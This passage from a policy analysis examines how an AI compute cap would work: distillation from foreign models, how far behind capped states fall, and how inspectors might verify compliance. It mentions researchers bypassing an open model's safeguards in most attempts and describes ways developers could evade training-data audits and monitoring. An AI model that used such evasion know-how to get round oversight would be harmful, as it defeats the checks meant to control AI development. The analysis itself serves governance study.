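| 0.25 | 12 months | 21 months |
| 0.55 | about 8 months | about 14 months |

The last value of r comes from two growth rates. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, and Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the computation needed for a given ability. If the computation behind the best foreign model grows as fast as those additions, its developers gain a factor of 7.5 (2.5 × 3) each year from hardware and methods together. The capped state gains only the factor of 3 from methods, so r is ln 3 / ln 7.5, or about 0.55.

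That is probably too optimistic for the state. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that developers with the most computing power have produced many of the most notable innovations, and that those with less are unlikely to find new ones much faster. The state would learn of some improvements through publications and departing employees, but it could not use all of them at once. A new base model trained with 10²⁴ operations would use about a fifth of the computation used for the open models of 2025. At a threefold improvement per year, the state would need nearly 18 months to match those models with that much computation. Until then, it would do better to keep post-training the last model it had downloaded.

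A year without releases would matter a good deal. Claude Fable 5, from June, scored 163 on Epoch AI's general index, and Fable 5.2 scored 174 by early November. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, but if that pace continued, a state that made no progress of its own would fall another 26 points behind in a year. According to SCSP, the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by about that much in September 2023.

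### Whether open-weight progress depends on closed models

The supply of open-weight models might shrink if their developers also lost access to closed models. This might happen if API providers cut off every suspected distiller, but not if they cut off only the capped state.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that Chinese laboratories would manage without foreign APIs because their largest gains come from reinforcement learning rather than distilled text. Without a teacher model, a laboratory could repeatedly train its model on the model's own correct answers, though this would take some extra computation. It could also hire Chinese experts to write solutions, as American companies do at home. The essay concedes that laboratories prefer distillation because it is much cheaper.

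Xu likewise expects only "a temporary setback for some labs", and thinks independent companies would suffer more than large ones that have plenty of their own data. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that Kimi's success owed a great deal to talent, infrastructure and resources.

Raschka's series provides some evidence for this view. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the frontier when it came out in 2024, and Meta is not among the companies accused of distilling rivals' models. A developer with enough computing power can apparently stay close to the frontier without such help.

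Recent events have been harder to interpret. After Kimi K3 in July, Chinese companies released no flagship model for about three months, while American companies released several. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, 佘 (2026) reports that critics took the lull as proof that the new defences against distillation had worked. Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which 佘 presents as a counterexample. By Raschka's measure, Moonshot's lag at release fell from 95 days for K3 to 64 for K3.1 Pro.

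But K3.1 Pro doesn't show what happens without closed teachers. Moonshot could have trained it on saved answers, or on new ones from Google's and Meta's models, which it had reportedly switched to. The delay to Z.AI's GLM-5.5 suggests some dependence on closed teachers.

Cybersecurity is a better test because closed models' answers on it are hard to get. Anthropic gave only selected customers access to Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on its own. About five months later, GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026). AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, which dates from June, on three new simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest one.

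Z.AI and Moonshot therefore probably developed much of their models' cybersecurity skill without copying it directly, though distilled skills in programming and long tasks may have helped. Open models trail closed ones by about five to seven months in cybersecurity and three to four in general, so lacking a closed teacher may set a well-equipped laboratory back two or three months. This estimate is tentative because cybersecurity and general capability also differ in how they are tested and how much effort developers give them.

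If it is roughly right, closing the APIs to everyone would slow the supply of open weights without ending it. The same can't be assumed of a capped state's own laboratories, because the main substitute for distillation is reinforcement learning, and R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about six times the draft's limit for post-training.

### Under a universal cap

Measuring the lag in months is much less useful once closed frontier models stop improving. The remaining gap is in ability, currently 31 points on Raschka's index between Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Closing the APIs would protect that gap. Distillation could narrow it, but once the student models had caught up, they would have no new foreign models to learn from.

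This makes each distilled answer less valuable than under a one-sided cap, but gives distillers more time. Scher and colleagues expect their agreement might have to last for decades. A single account that received a million tokens a day would collect 3.65 billion in ten years, nearly as many as in DeepSeek's whole set. Access restrictions would therefore probably delay the spread of the frozen frontier by some years, not prevent it. A company that had never sold its best model could protect it much longer by continuing to withhold it.

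The months before a cap took effect would be risky. Developers would have reason to finish their largest training runs, and their rivals would have reason to collect as many model answers as possible while better teacher models were still coming out.

Distillation might also improve the frontier slightly. Different models are best at different things, and a state could merge several teachers' skills into one student, as DeepSeek does with its own specialists. The student might be more useful than any one teacher without beating the best of them at any single skill. Surpassing the best teacher would take new training methods or reinforcement learning within the limits, and distillation would then spread each improvement to other models.

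All this assumes that the cap is universal. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest country would catch up in a couple of years. Starting from both countries' open weights, it might catch up sooner.

### What an agreement could add

Restricting open releases would do the most to stop a capped state from benefiting from larger foreign runs. An agreement could ban developers from publishing weights from runs above the cap, or make them wait before doing so. A one-year delay would lengthen the lag from about three months to about fifteen. But under a one-sided cap, the rule would have to bind countries that had not limited their own training, and they might see little reason to accept it. The rule also wouldn't affect models that people have already downloaded.

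Everyone who uses open models would be worse off. AISI lists private hosting, adaptation to particular tasks and some kinds of safety research among the benefits of open models. They are also cheap. On cybersecurity tasks that both models could solve reliably, AISI paid $6.12 per task for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6. But a delay would give defenders more time before dangerous abilities became public. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts.

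Tighter limits on post-training would address what a state does with a model after downloading it. Lowering the threshold enough to catch an R1-style run would burden university research. A more practical rule might count all the post-training a state applies to a large model and its descendants toward a single limit of 10²³ operations, so that nobody could avoid the limit by splitting the work into smaller runs. This would catch sustained reinforcement learning on a downloaded model. It would still miss small student models, and a developer could hide a model's ancestry by training a fresh base model on the old one's answers. Hospitals and companies that adapt open models would have to keep records, and repairs to a model's safeguards would count toward the same limit.

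Audits of training data would catch distillation most directly. Inspectors could search the data for published trace collections and for text that matched foreign providers' records. To check that a developer had handed over the real data, they could repeat part of the training and compare the result. Scher and Thiergart discuss this partial re-running in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). It would need a secure data centre that both sides trusted, which they call "a tall order".

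An audit would catch careless copying in large, declared training runs, but it would often miss text the developer had rewritten and would miss any undeclared training. Interviews and whistleblower protection could help uncover these cases, since people have to collect and prepare the data. An audit would also require developers to show foreign inspectors some of their most valuable secrets, along with any personal information in the data.

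Inspectors could try to catch a state producing traces from an open-weight teacher by monitoring large-scale generation. Warning signs would include long runs of problems with known answers, many attempts at each problem, and software that discarded the wrong attempts. But reinforcement learning, safety testing and ordinary scientific work can look much the same. Scher and Thiergart consider such monitoring difficult because inspectors must know about every running copy of the model. They suggest keeping the weights inside one closely watched data centre, which is impossible once anyone can download them.

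One of the verification methods they favour, slow connections between groups of chips, wouldn't help here either. The connections would be fast enough to let a model's text out but too slow for the data that large-scale training exchanges, and a distiller needs only the text. DeepSeek's whole set of 4.3 billion tokens would take up about 17 gigabytes, assuming four bytes per token, and would fit on a memory stick.

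Inspectors would therefore have to examine the models' outputs as well as how much data left the building. This would expose what companies, government offices and private citizens were asking, and a state would probably refuse it for military or intelligence work. The monitoring would work best for teacher models as large as Kimi K3, which are hard to run outside declared facilities, but it could miss smaller ones such as R1.
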